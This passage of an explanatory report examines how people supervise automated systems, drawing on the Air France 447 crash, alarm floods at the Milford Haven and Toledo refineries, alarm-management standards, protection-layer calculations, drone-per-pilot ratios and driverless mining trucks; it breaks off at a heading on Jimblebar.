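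In 1974, a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 climbed out of New York with its probe heating off. Ice blocked the Pitot probes, and the displayed speed rose. When the stall warning went off, the crew took the vibration for a sign of excessive speed, tried to slow down, and stalled. The 727 had no computers to stop a pilot from stalling it, but its crew made much the same mistake as the crew of Air France 447. This suggests that false airspeed readings can mislead pilots whether or not automation has weakened their skills.

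Crew coordination also failed. The captain left without giving instructions for crossing the storms, and implicitly named the less experienced copilot as his relief. The other copilot gradually took the lead, but neither man acknowledged it. After the autopilot disconnected, the monitoring pilot turned to the ECAM. This is the normal division of work, but it left nobody checking the flight path, except for about 12 seconds when he saw the nose come down a little and then went back to the fault. Late in the sequence he took control, and his colleague took it back almost at once without saying so.

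### Practice, hand skill and thinking

The best-known test of how automation affects pilots' skills came five years after the crash. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. According to Inside Science, the researchers first turned off the autopilot, so the pilots steered by hand but still followed the computer's guidance. Then they turned off the guidance, and finally everything else, leaving the pilots to work out from basic instruments where they were and where they should be going. One measure was the share of tasks in which a pilot strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

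The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even those who said they rarely practised. The mental skills needed for manual flying had declined more. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner and colleagues concluded that keeping these skills may depend on how actively pilots follow the flight while the automation is flying.

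Bainbridge expected both kinds of skill to fade, and this result supports her on knowledge more than on manual control. But the study was small and tested pilots at only one point in their careers, so any weak skills may have decayed or may never have been strong. It also did not cover handling an A330 near its ceiling under alternate law, which the flying pilot had hardly practised. Still, it suggests that a few extra hand-flown approaches each month would not have prepared the crew of flight 447. They needed practice at working out what confusing instrument readings meant while also flying the aircraft.

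### Changes in training and the verdict of 2026

The BEA made 41 safety recommendations on subjects including pilot training, simulators, cockpit design, the relief of the captain and how airlines learn from incidents. Razomua.media's *17 years after AF447 disaster* reports that Air France replaced the speed probes across its fleet. Airbus introduced its first stall-recovery procedure, which starts with lowering the nose. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a rule requiring airline pilots to practise recovery from full stalls in a simulator. The 2009 crash of a Colgan Air turboprop, whose captain had also pulled up in response to a stall warning, contributed more to that rule than flight 447 did.

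A lower French court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023. It found errors of imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each of them €225,000, the maximum, according to the court's published key points (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

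The court's list of faults, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), rejects the argument that only the pilots were to blame. It holds that Airbus should have displayed, within seconds, a message explaining the cause of the failure, provided a stall-recovery procedure, rated the failure as more serious than "major", and told airlines sooner what it knew. It also faults Air France for training its crews inadequately and making too little use of their reports of similar icing in 2008 and 2009. Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, and noted that prosecutors had not asked for a conviction.

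The pilots already knew that they had lost their airspeed readings, so a message that only repeated this might have changed little. To be useful, the message would have had to connect the fault to a procedure, a connection that neither these pilots nor those on the 13 earlier flights made unaided.

### Leaving one pilot alone in cruise

While the case was going through the courts, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was studying whether an airliner could cruise with a single pilot at the controls. Under the proposal, called extended minimum crew operations, two pilots would handle take-off and landing. One would rest for long periods in between, most likely outside the flight deck, according to a paper by the European pilots' association ECA, which opposes the idea. Longer rests would let airlines fly long routes without a third pilot.

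The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre did the research, and EASA published it in June 2025. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes the main conclusion, that nobody can currently demonstrate "an equivalent level of safety" to a normal crew. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the risks that present cockpits cannot adequately reduce, including a pilot falling ill, becoming drowsy or making an error that no colleague is there to catch. The researchers also studied sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, because the resting pilot might have to take over at short notice.

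EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* found that proof was missing, a weaker finding than some headlines implied, and it carries a notice that its opinions are the contractor's and not the agency's. EASA still paused its work on new rules in response. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* reports that cockpits would first need automatic backups and systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. A report by AFM.aero describes the pause as temporary and expects Airbus to continue its research. At the start of 2026, the proposal was therefore a research topic that no European rule permitted in operation.

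Both sides can cite Flight 447. It crashed with two pilots in their seats, so a second pilot does not guarantee safety. But it was the second pilot who noticed the climb, and a lone pilot would have had to fly, diagnose the problem and call for help at the same time. The captain was resting, as one pilot would be under the proposal. His colleague started calling him 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and he arrived 52 seconds later. Experts told the appeal court that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. It fell through that height at about the time he arrived, which left him almost no time to understand a situation he had not seen develop.

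### Handing over with bad information

The autopilot disconnected because its airspeed measurements conflicted. The same measurements fed the pilots' displays, so the crew had to take over when their information was least reliable. Any system that hands over control when its sensor readings conflict will tend to do so when the operators' information is also poor.

An autopilot that stays on can act on false speed readings, so disconnecting it on Flight 447 was not necessarily wrong. In 1996 a Birgenair Boeing 757 took off from the Dominican Republic with a blocked probe, which made the captain's airspeed display read too high. In response, the autopilot raised the nose and the automatic throttle cut the power, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. On two of the 13 flights that the BEA examined, crews re-engaged the autopilot when two speed readings agreed but were both wrong.

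Between these extremes, a computer could in principle have held a fixed pitch and thrust for a minute or two and told the crew why. The procedure for unreliable airspeed is similar. Pilots switch off the automatic systems, set a fixed pitch and thrust (in cruise, a pitch of 5 degrees), and then look for the fault. None of this requires a speed reading, and the instruments that measure pitch were working. Freezing the controls would not have been enough, because the thrust had locked at 84 per cent when level flight needed about 95, and the aircraft would have slowly lost speed. The computer would have needed to hold the correct settings only briefly, because the left-hand speed display was correct again 31 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

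## The Milford Haven refinery explosion: operators overwhelmed by alarms

On Sunday 24 July 1994, a pipe broke at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, in south-west Wales, and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded. Like the crew of flight 447, the refinery's operators did not work out what was happening, although they had about five hours and the crew had less than four and a half minutes. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, published its full report in 1997.

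### From the storm to the explosion

That morning a severe electrical storm disturbed several parts of the site at once. Lightning started a fire at the crude distillation unit, which supplied the Pembroke Cracking Company's plant, and staff shut that unit down. Over the morning they also shut down all of the plant's units except the fluidised catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

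The fault that led to the explosion was in the equipment that separates the cracker's products. Part of this equipment, the debutaniser, is a tall column that boils butane and lighter gases out of incoming liquid. The gases leave at the top, and the remaining liquid leaves through a valve at the bottom. During the upset this valve closed. When liquid began to flow into the column again, the control system showed the valve as open, but it was still shut.

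The column filled up, and its contents could then escape only through the pressure relief system, which carries excess gas to the flare, a tall burner. On the way they entered the flare knock-out drum, a vessel that catches liquid so that only gas reaches the flame. The drum could not hold so much liquid. Some of it broke through into the outlet pipe, which failed, and the escaping mixture ignited about 110 metres away. The explosion also put the flare system out of action, so the safest course was to cool the nearby vessels and let the fires burn. The last fire went out on Tuesday evening.

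HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the causes poor maintenance and a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed. It also criticises the attempts to keep the cracker running. The operators were trying to lower the pressure and restart the unit's gas compressor, which addressed symptoms while liquid kept entering the column. Stopping the feed would have protected the column even if nobody knew why it was filling.

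### What the operators could see

The alarm display showed about 20 alarms per screen, and new alarms pushed older ones onto later pages. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to deal with 275 alarms, an average of 25 a minute. At that rate, a screen filled in about 48 seconds, so an operator who spent a minute on one problem came back to a screen of new alarms. If the two had split the alarms evenly, each operator would have had less than five seconds to read, understand and respond to an alarm.

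The system also prioritised alarms poorly, so an urgent alarm looked much like the trivial ones around it. No display gave an overview of the process. The operators had to call up each part of the plant separately and combine the readings in their heads during the busiest minutes of the day. In Endsley's terms, they had plenty to perceive but little help in understanding it, and the valve they perceived as open was actually closed.

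A simple calculation would have exposed the fault. Over any period,

change in a vessel's contents = what goes in − what comes out.

Suppose a column receives 100 tonnes of liquid an hour, of which 30 should leave as gas at the top and 70 as liquid at the bottom. If the bottom valve sticks shut, the contents grow by 70 tonnes an hour. Operators could see this at a glance on a screen that showed 100 going in, 30 coming out at the top and nothing at the bottom. The screen would also contradict the valve indicator, because it would use the measured flow in the pipe, not the valve's reported position.

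A mass balance will not reveal a leak of one tonne an hour if each flow meter can be wrong by 3 per cent, and a meter that has run off its scale will make the balance badly wrong. But a blocked outlet produces a far larger imbalance. HSE recommended that displays give an overview of the process, with mass balance summaries where appropriate.

### The same pattern in Ohio in 2022

A fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, shows how slowly such advice can spread. On 20 September 2022, after a day of upsets in several units, liquid naphtha, a flammable oil product similar to petrol, overflowed into a drum meant for fuel gas. Two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, released some of it to the ground while trying to drain the drum. The vapour ignited and killed them.

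The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) counts 3,712 alarms at one control console in the 12 hours up to the fire. At 5.41 pm an operator tried to relieve a high level elsewhere by opening a valve that sent naphtha towards the gas system. The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6.10, but nobody in the control room radioed the workers outside until 6.17. The console received 55 alarms in those seven minutes. The high-level alarm was colour-coded as high priority, but this evidently did not help the operators enough.

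When the operators did respond, they addressed the wrong problem, asking colleagues to check and drain the drum, as they often did, while the open valve kept filling it. The CSB concluded that the operators could have prevented the fire or made it less severe by recognising the source of the liquid and closing the valve. It also noted that a display of the material balance could have shown them where the liquid was coming from. The board had recommended such displays after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, but the Toledo operators still had none for this part of the plant.

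| Situation | Alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Benchmark for steady running | About 1 |
| Start of an alarm flood | More than 10 |
| Toledo, average over 12 hours | 52 |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | 250 |
| Toledo, busiest ten minutes of the evening shift | 281 |

In January 2022 the same console in Toledo had averaged fewer than five alarms an hour, well within the benchmark, and had been in flood about 0.2 per cent of the time. Low averages are worth having, because operators stop believing a system that constantly gives false alarms, but they are a poor guide to how the system will behave when several units go wrong together. A manager who looked only at the Toledo averages would have thought the alarm system was in good order.

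### How alarm management developed

In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. EEMUA says users of alarm systems developed the guide with input from HSE. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 later set out similar principles as formal requirements.

All three define an alarm narrowly, as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. A message that a pump has started as planned may belong in a log, but it should not sound a buzzer. HSE adds that every alarm should have a defined response, and should sound early enough for the operator to carry it out before the situation escalates. If a tank's level rises by 2.5 percentage points a minute and the operator needs eight minutes to stop it, the alarm must sound at 80 per cent or lower to prevent an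 overflow. Setting it at 60 per cent would give the operator more time, but the alarm might then sound during normal operation, and the operator would learn to ignore it.

Plants apply these tests through alarm rationalisation, in which a team reviews possible alarms one by one, decides which to keep and records the reasons. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) suggests that existing plants with reasonable alarm figures can begin with the "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. If most alarms have the wrong priority, it recommends reviewing the full list.

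The usual target is for about 80 per cent of alarms to be low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, a larger share of high-priority alarms means that either the plant is grossly unsafe or the priorities are wrong. Meeting the target would not have been enough at Milford Haven, because 5 per cent of the 275 alarms would still have been about 14 high-priority alarms in 11 minutes, which is itself an alarm flood.

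Suppression goes further by keeping an active alarm from reaching the operator. Operators can shelve a nuisance alarm for a limited time, and designers can build suppression into the system's logic. When a compressor stops, for instance, low flow and low pressure downstream are inevitable, so the system can report the stopped compressor and hide the ten alarms that follow from it. But one of those alarms might also have a second cause, such as a broken pipe that lowers the pressure, which the operator could then miss. Someone therefore has to consider in advance what each rule could hide. The fourth edition of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), includes an example of a hazard study for this purpose.

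The benchmark of one alarm in ten minutes is based on an estimate of how long an alarm takes to handle. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, an operator needs ten minutes on average to assess the situation, correct it and see the process respond. A flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five. Setting the end threshold lower prevents a rate that hovers around ten from counting as a new flood every few minutes.

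These numbers are hard to reconcile. If each alarm takes ten minutes, ten alarms represent 100 minutes of work, and an operator has fallen behind long before the official start of a flood. The higher figure makes more sense as the point beyond which operators can no longer sort the urgent alarms from the rest. That figure is a convention for large plants with central control rooms. Other workplaces need their own, including those where remote staff may receive a surge of requests from robotaxis.

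The 2024 edition of EEMUA 191 left all of this in place. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that the edition has a new structure, terms that match the latest standards and new material on remote sites. The guidance now covers unstaffed control rooms, how to get information to remote staff, and the role of on-site workers in handling alarms. This extends the third edition's advice on plants spread over a wide area. The accident summaries now include the Toledo fire alongside Milford Haven.

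### Protection that does not wait for the operator

HSE's full report on Milford Haven also recommended that a plant's ultimate safety should not rely on an operator's response to a control-system alarm. Better alarms make operators more likely to prevent an accident, but the plant still needs another safeguard in case they fail to do so.

Independent protection has its own sensor, logic and means of making the process safe. On a vessel that might overfill, a separate level sensor could trigger a device that shuts a separate inlet valve when the vessel is 95 per cent full. This would work even if the main control system showed the outlet valve as open, or the operators were still reading through pages of alarms. The arrangement remains the same if an AI system replaces the main controller, provided that the AI cannot change or disable the protective device.

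After the Toledo fire, the refinery's new owner made two changes that reduce the need for quick human action. An automatic valve now drains the fuel gas drum when the level reaches 5 per cent, and a limit in the control system stops operators from opening the naphtha valve more than 41 per cent. Neither safeguard is clearly independent in the strict sense. The CSB describes the limit as "control-based", so a failure of the control system might remove it, and operators can bypass the automatic draining. The refinery also adopted guidance from EEMUA 191 and, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*, now tracks when a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

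### How much credit a human response gets

Companies often use layer of protection analysis to decide how much protection a process needs. An analyst estimates how often something will go wrong, then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each layer of protection will fail. A layer that fails one time in ten reduces the risk by a factor of ten.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas and other industries* gives that factor of ten as the most a plant can claim for an ordinary safety alarm with an operator's response. To claim more, a plant must treat the whole arrangement as a safety instrumented system under the much stricter standard IEC 61511, which allows an operator to be part of such a system. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* likewise equates one credit for an alarm response with a failure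 probability of 0.1, and describes a tool for checking whether even that credit is justified.

The figure covers the equipment as well as the operator. If the sensor, alarm and valve together fail 3 per cent of the time, the operator must respond correctly on about 93 per cent of the remaining occasions for the whole layer to work nine times in ten. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, lists common errors in these analyses, including forgetting the equipment, using failure rates from unrelated situations, and making incorrect desk-based assumptions about how operators do a job.

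An example shows how the credit compares with an automatic shutdown. Suppose a vessel overfills whenever its control system fails dangerously and nothing intervenes. Chambers explains that, under IEC 61511, a plant may not assume that an ordinary control system fails less often than 0.00001 times an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the analyst must assume at least 0.0876 failures a year, or about one every 11 years.

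For the shutdown system, the average probability of failing when needed is approximately

rate of hidden dangerous failures × time between tests ÷ 2.

The division by two is there because a hidden failure can begin at any time between tests and on average goes unnoticed for half the interval. If such failures occur 0.01 times a year and staff test the system annually, the probability is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.005.

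| Protection | Probability of failure when needed | Average time between overfills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 11 years |
| Alarm and operator | 0.1 | 114 years |
| Automatic shutdown | 0.005 | About 2,300 years |
| Both | 0.0005 | About 23,000 years |

In this example the shutdown system is 20 times as reliable as the operator, but the difference depends on the numbers chosen. The least demanding grade of safety instrumented system might be only slightly more reliable than the operator's response to an alarm. Testing the system every ten years instead of every year would raise its failure probability to about 0.05 and remove most of its advantage.

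### When the layers are not independent

The multiplication is valid only if the failure of one part does not make the others more likely to fail. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* requires a valid layer to be independent, specific, auditable and dependable. According to Chambers, an operator's response is not independent, and HSE would not accept any credit for it, if the operator acts through a valve or other device that belongs to another protective layer, relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm display, or has other demands on their time.

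The second case is easy to overlook. If the vessel overfills because its level sensor has stuck at 60 per cent, an alarm that uses the same sensor will not sound. For that kind of failure, the probability that the operator fails to prevent the overfill rises from 0.1 to 1, and the expected interval between overfills falls from 114 years to 11.

Alarm floods are an example of the third. Suppose one control failure in five happens during a flood, and operators miss the relevant alarm half the time during floods and a tenth of the time otherwise. The overall probability of a missed alarm is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18, and the interval falls to about 63 years. The 50% miss rate is an assumption, and the chance of missing any particular alarm was probably higher in the last minutes at Milford Haven.

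Automatic protection can also lose its independence. If 5 per cent of control failures also disable the shutdown system, perhaps because both use the same valve, the shutdown system's failure probability rises from 0.005 to about 0.055. The interval between overfills drops from 2,300 years to about 210. This is still better than the operator alone, but the shared part removes more than nine-tenths of the benefit. Fitting a second valve would improve the design far more than buying a better sensor.

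Operators and managers also put off shutting down partly because it interrupts production and because restarting a large unit is itself risky. At Toledo, an emergency shutdown of one unit on the morning of the fire left the unit that supplied it running, with fewer places to send its naphtha. The refinery's procedure for diverting the flow to storage did not anticipate that storage might be unable to take it all, and operators had no guidance on which conditions required shutting down the supplying unit as well. The CSB recommended that the refinery specify when an upset has become too difficult to manage, so that operators would not have to decide this for the first time during a flood of alarms.

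## Experiments on how many vehicles one person can supervise

The operators at Milford Haven controlled one plant. A company with a fleet of drones or driverless vehicles must also decide how many machines to assign to each supervisor, and much of what it saves through automation depends on that number. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise at an acceptable level of performance. Researchers began estimating it when one drone usually needed several operators.

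### The basic estimate

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from the way a robot's performance declines when nobody attends to it. Their example is a simple robot that travels in whatever direction the user sets and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long it then needs a person to bring it back to that level. Each machine therefore takes up a fixed share of a person's time:

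interaction time ÷ (neglect time + interaction time).

Fan-out is the inverse of this share, which simplifies to

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Suppose a drone flies acceptably for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. During those 300 seconds the operator can help ten other drones, so one person can supervise an estimated 11 drones.

A designer can raise the estimate by lengthening the neglect time or shortening the interaction time, but changing one often affects the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic and then works alone for a long time, but writing the orders might take so long that the operator gains nothing. Slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it then gets less done. The neglect time also depends partly on the operator, because people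 who distrust a robot intervene before they need to.

One way to measure fan-out is to keep adding robots until the team's results stop improving. A quicker way is to give someone more robots than they can use and measure the average number working at once. Both methods can underestimate how many robots the person could manage. If there are only two targets to reach, a third robot is useless, and robots that start in the same corner get in each other's way. Olsen and Goodrich also warned that each robot takes more effort as the number grows, because the operator has to remember what all of them are doing. An interaction that takes 30 seconds with one drone may take longer with 11.

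### Adding the time machines spend waiting

The basic estimate assumes that each machine needs help just as the operator finishes with the last one, and that the operator notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped both assumptions. A machine may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another, or it may wait because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. They added both delays to the interaction time:

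fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

If the drones in the example wait an average of 45 seconds before each interaction, the estimate falls from 11 drones to 300 ÷ 75 + 1 = 5.

The correction is easiest to justify for unnoticed problems. An operator who takes 45 seconds to notice a drone in trouble and 30 to help it has used 75 seconds, and five such drones take up all of the operator's time. But when a drone waits in a queue, the operator is helping another drone, and the formula has already counted that time. For queues, the correction is better seen as a penalty for leaving drones in a poor state. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit and do not claim that it predicts exactly how many vehicles a person could control.

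### The experiment with four drones

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew their own routes. The operators changed the plan when something unexpected happened, answered questions from a simulated superior and, in most versions of the task, authorised the arming and firing of weapons. Nine of the 12 were officers or officer cadets, and nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated a real drone. After up to two hours of training, each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

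Each participant used one of four displays. The simplest listed the schedule in a table, and the second drew it as a timeline. The third also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at the same time and suggested how to move a target's deadline. With the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

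Unnoticed problems caused by far the most delay, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 82 for interactions and 35 for queues. Typically, an operator forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a danger area. In the busier session, drones waited significantly longer in queues and because of unnoticed problems, but the interactions did not take significantly longer. Including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. Even for operators whose computer did the firing, the estimate fell by 36 per cent, because they still had to notice when a plan needed changing.

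The display with suggestions was meant to spread out the operators' work, but it unexpectedly gave them another task that competed for their attention. Following a suggestion removed one conflict in the schedule but sometimes created another, and operators kept trying to perfect the schedule when they had nothing else to do. Meanwhile they lost track of their four drones and were not controlling them effectively, and long queues formed late in the busier session.

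The percentages are rough, since only three people used each display and the waits varied greatly. Every trial used four drones, so the limit was calculated from the delays measured with that fleet rather than found by adding drones until performance collapsed. The simulation ran several times faster than a real strike, in which operators would have had longer quiet periods. The finding that operators' failure to notice problems causes more delay than queueing is more useful than any estimate of how many drones one person can supervise.

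### Too much work and too little

Utilisation is the share of time an operator spends on tasks, including thinking. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70 per cent of the time performed significantly worse. The basic estimate of 11 drones would keep the operator busy 100 per cent of the time. Each drone in that example takes up about 9 per cent of the operator's time, so seven drones take up 64 per cent and eight exceed the 70 per cent threshold.

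The 70 per cent figure is a rule of thumb that counts every busy minute equally, although ten minutes of routine confirmations probably tire a person less than ten minutes of replanning four missions. In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one person could control from one to 12 aircraft, or from one to eight ground vehicles, depending on how automated the vehicles were.

False alarms also take time. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) object that the basic estimate ignores them. If each real request in the example came with a false one that took 15 seconds to dismiss, the operator could manage 7 drones instead of 11.

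A supervisor with too little to do can also become bored and complacent and lose track of the situation. Cummings and Mitchell mention this risk but did not test it, and even their quieter session had a new event about every four minutes. The evidence for the risk comes mainly from the vigilance research that Bainbridge relied on.

Very reliable machines make it hard to find a workload between the two extremes. If a drone needs 30 seconds of help once every two hours, a person with ten drones gets a request every 12 minutes and is busy 4 per cent of the time. Keeping that person busy half the time would take 120 drones, which would all depend on one supervisor when something went wrong. It may be better to give the supervisor fewer drones and other useful work that is easy to interrupt. The 1993 gauge experiment suggests that the second task would make the person worse at spotting problems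 unaided, so this arrangement is better suited to supervisors who respond to requests for help than to those who must watch for problems themselves.

### When several machines need help at once

One person can attend to eleven drones that each need 30 seconds in every 330, but only if the drones need attention in turn. Real requests arrive irregularly, so some drones have to wait, and an average ratio is a poor guide to the worst ten minutes of a shift. A queueing model calculates these delays.

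In a simple version, one operator notices every request immediately and answers them in order. The drones need help independently of each other, and their neglect and interaction times vary randomly around averages of 300 and 30 seconds, following the exponential distribution that such models commonly use. Let r be the interaction time divided by the neglect time, which is 0.1 here. The probability that n drones out of N need help at the same moment is proportional to

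N! ÷ (N − n)! × rⁿ.

Setting n to zero gives the share of the time when the operator is free, and the rest is the utilisation. The average wait in the queue is then

N × interaction time ÷ utilisation − neglect time − interaction time.

| Drones | Operator busy | Chance that a drone must wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 35% | 14 seconds |
| 8 | 66% | 59% | 33 seconds |
| 11 | 84% | 79% | 64 seconds |

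With 11 drones the operator is busy less than 100 per cent of the time, because drones that are already waiting make no new requests. Going from five drones to 11 roughly doubles the operator's workload but more than quadruples the average wait. The model also shows why Cummings and Mitchell's formula should not use a single waiting time: the wait depends on the size of the fleet, which is the number the formula is supposed to find.

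These figures are optimistic because the model assumes that drones run into trouble independently, whereas a sudden wind can affect every drone in the area. If all 11 request help at once, the last one waits five minutes, even if the operator works without pausing or making mistakes. That delay is acceptable if the drone can land safely by itself, but not if it circles until its battery runs out.

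### The ratios in use in 2026

Supervising delivery drones takes much less work than supervising the simulated military ones. Wing, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs delivery flights in several states from remote centres. Blanks explains in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery* that Wing's pilots have no joystick or live camera picture. The drones plan and fly their own routes, while the pilots watch the weather, other air traffic and the state of the system, and respond to alerts. At UPS's drone subsidiary, a pilot could choose between four commands (hold, reverse course, resume and emergency landing), according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023). Choosing one of these should take far less time than rewriting a flight plan.

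The number of drones per pilot still varies widely. UPS planned to begin its remote flights in 2023 with one drone per pilot. One pilot at Flytrex, which delivers food near Dallas, watches up to ten at his busiest, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a profile in MIT Technology Review. He named weather as the most common hazard and recalled bringing back a drone when the wind picked up seconds after take-off. Zipline (2026), in slides for an international aviation meeting in May 2026, lists a ratio of one pilot to 100 aircraft among its key approvals but doesn't name the regulator that granted it. In some Australian mines, one controller oversees about 25 driverless trucks.

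Zipline also has permission for a much smaller ratio, though such ratios mean little without their conditions. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) lets one of its pilots fly up to ten drones until July 2027, but only over areas closed to outsiders, with observers watching the sky and no paid deliveries. Each drone must have an independent system that can end its flight safely if the main controls fail, and a fault in one drone must not affect the others.

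For one pilot to supervise 100 drones and stay below 70 per cent utilisation, each drone can take up no more than 0.7 per cent of the pilot's time. If each interaction lasts 30 seconds, a drone can need help only once every 71 minutes of flight, roughly, compared with every seven minutes in a fleet of ten. That is plausible for a mature aircraft on a calm day. But if all 100 needed individual help in a storm, the last would wait almost 50 minutes, so the drones must be able to respond to bad weather on their own, or the pilot must be able to recall them all with one command. Zipline reports more than 2.3 million deliveries without an injury or death, which is strong evidence that its system as a whole is safe. However, the figure does not separate out flights made at one to 100, so it cannot be used to determine how much the pilots contributed at that ratio.

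Counting only pilots can also make an operation seem to need fewer people than it does. When UPS moved a pilot from the site to a remote centre, one example route needed three observers instead of two, as well as the pilot. UPS wanted to replace the observers with radar, but it would still have kept ground crew to inspect the drones before flight. Wing also sends local staff when someone has to handle an aircraft.

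The US rules for such flights are unfinished. A pilot must normally be able to see the drone at all times, as the FAA (2024) noted when it authorised Wing and Zipline to share airspace near Dallas. A proposed rule, Part 108, would make flights beyond the operator's sight routine. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline.

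The FAA's proposal sets no fixed ratio of drones to supervisors. The agency would judge plans to fly several drones case by case, according to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. A "flight coordinator" would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. Nilsson (2025) explains in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that a company could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. A standard delivery permit would also limit each company, but not each coordinator, to 100 aircraft. Australia's regulator, CASA, also requires approval before one pilot flies several drones, and its *Flying multiple drones at once* warns that the assessment takes several months.

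Including emergencies is sensible, because a fleet that one person can manage in ordinary conditions may be far too large in strong wind. Proving that a given number of drones meets the standard is harder. A company could do it by triggering simultaneous faults in a simulator and measuring how long each drone waits for the operator, but a log of uneventful flights would not be enough.

The coordinator would not need a pilot's certificate. DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that the industry increasingly relies on technology more than human intervention to keep flights safe. DroneUp, a delivery company, objects that the new role lacks the training standards and clear accountability of a remote pilot. Better training would help a coordinator judge the weather or recognise an unfamiliar fault, but if 20 drones need separate decisions at once, even an excellent pilot can make only one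 at a time.

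## Driverless haul trucks in Australian mines

Driverless haul trucks in open-pit mines share their roads with water carts, graders and light vehicles that have drivers inside. The trucks, of around 300 tonnes, carry ore and waste rock from excavators to crushers and dumps, day and night. Mines in Chile and Australia began using driverless trucks commercially in 2008. A Rio Tinto manager says in the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* that the main reason was the physical safety of the workforce.

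GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 driverless haul trucks worldwide in July 2026, including some that have the equipment but do not yet drive themselves. China has the most, with 3,843, followed by Australia. Australia had 1,024 in July 2025, up from 927 a year earlier, according to the trade publication Mining Technology. More than 90 per cent of Rio Tinto's truck fleet in the Pilbara, the iron-ore region of Western Australia, is now driverless, according to Evans in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*. The Roy Hill mine finished converting all 78 of its trucks in late 2025. They have hauled half a billion tonnes so far, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

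### Permission lines and safety bubbles

The trucks follow a digital map of the mine's roads, junctions and dumps. A builder, who holds one of the control-room jobs that automation created, updates the map as the pit changes shape. A controller manages the fleet and deals with whatever the system cannot resolve.

As a truck travels, the system reserves a stretch of road ahead of it, called the permission line. If another vehicle enters that stretch, the truck brakes. The truck also carries laser scanners that detect obstacles. Crewed vehicles broadcast their positions, and the system surrounds each one with a safety bubble that the trucks may not enter. A screen in the crewed vehicle shows the trucks and their permission lines, so the driver can see which way a truck will turn before it turns.

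The driver of a light vehicle can also close a whole area to the trucks by locking it electronically, and the trucks stay out until someone unlocks it. At one mine, trucks drove into working areas because light-vehicle drivers had forgotten to lock the areas or had not pressed the button properly.

The builder therefore sets limits, while the controller monitors the trucks and helps when called. A water cart driver has no supervisory title but may be the only person close enough to see a truck heading the wrong way.

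### The safety record at Jimblebar

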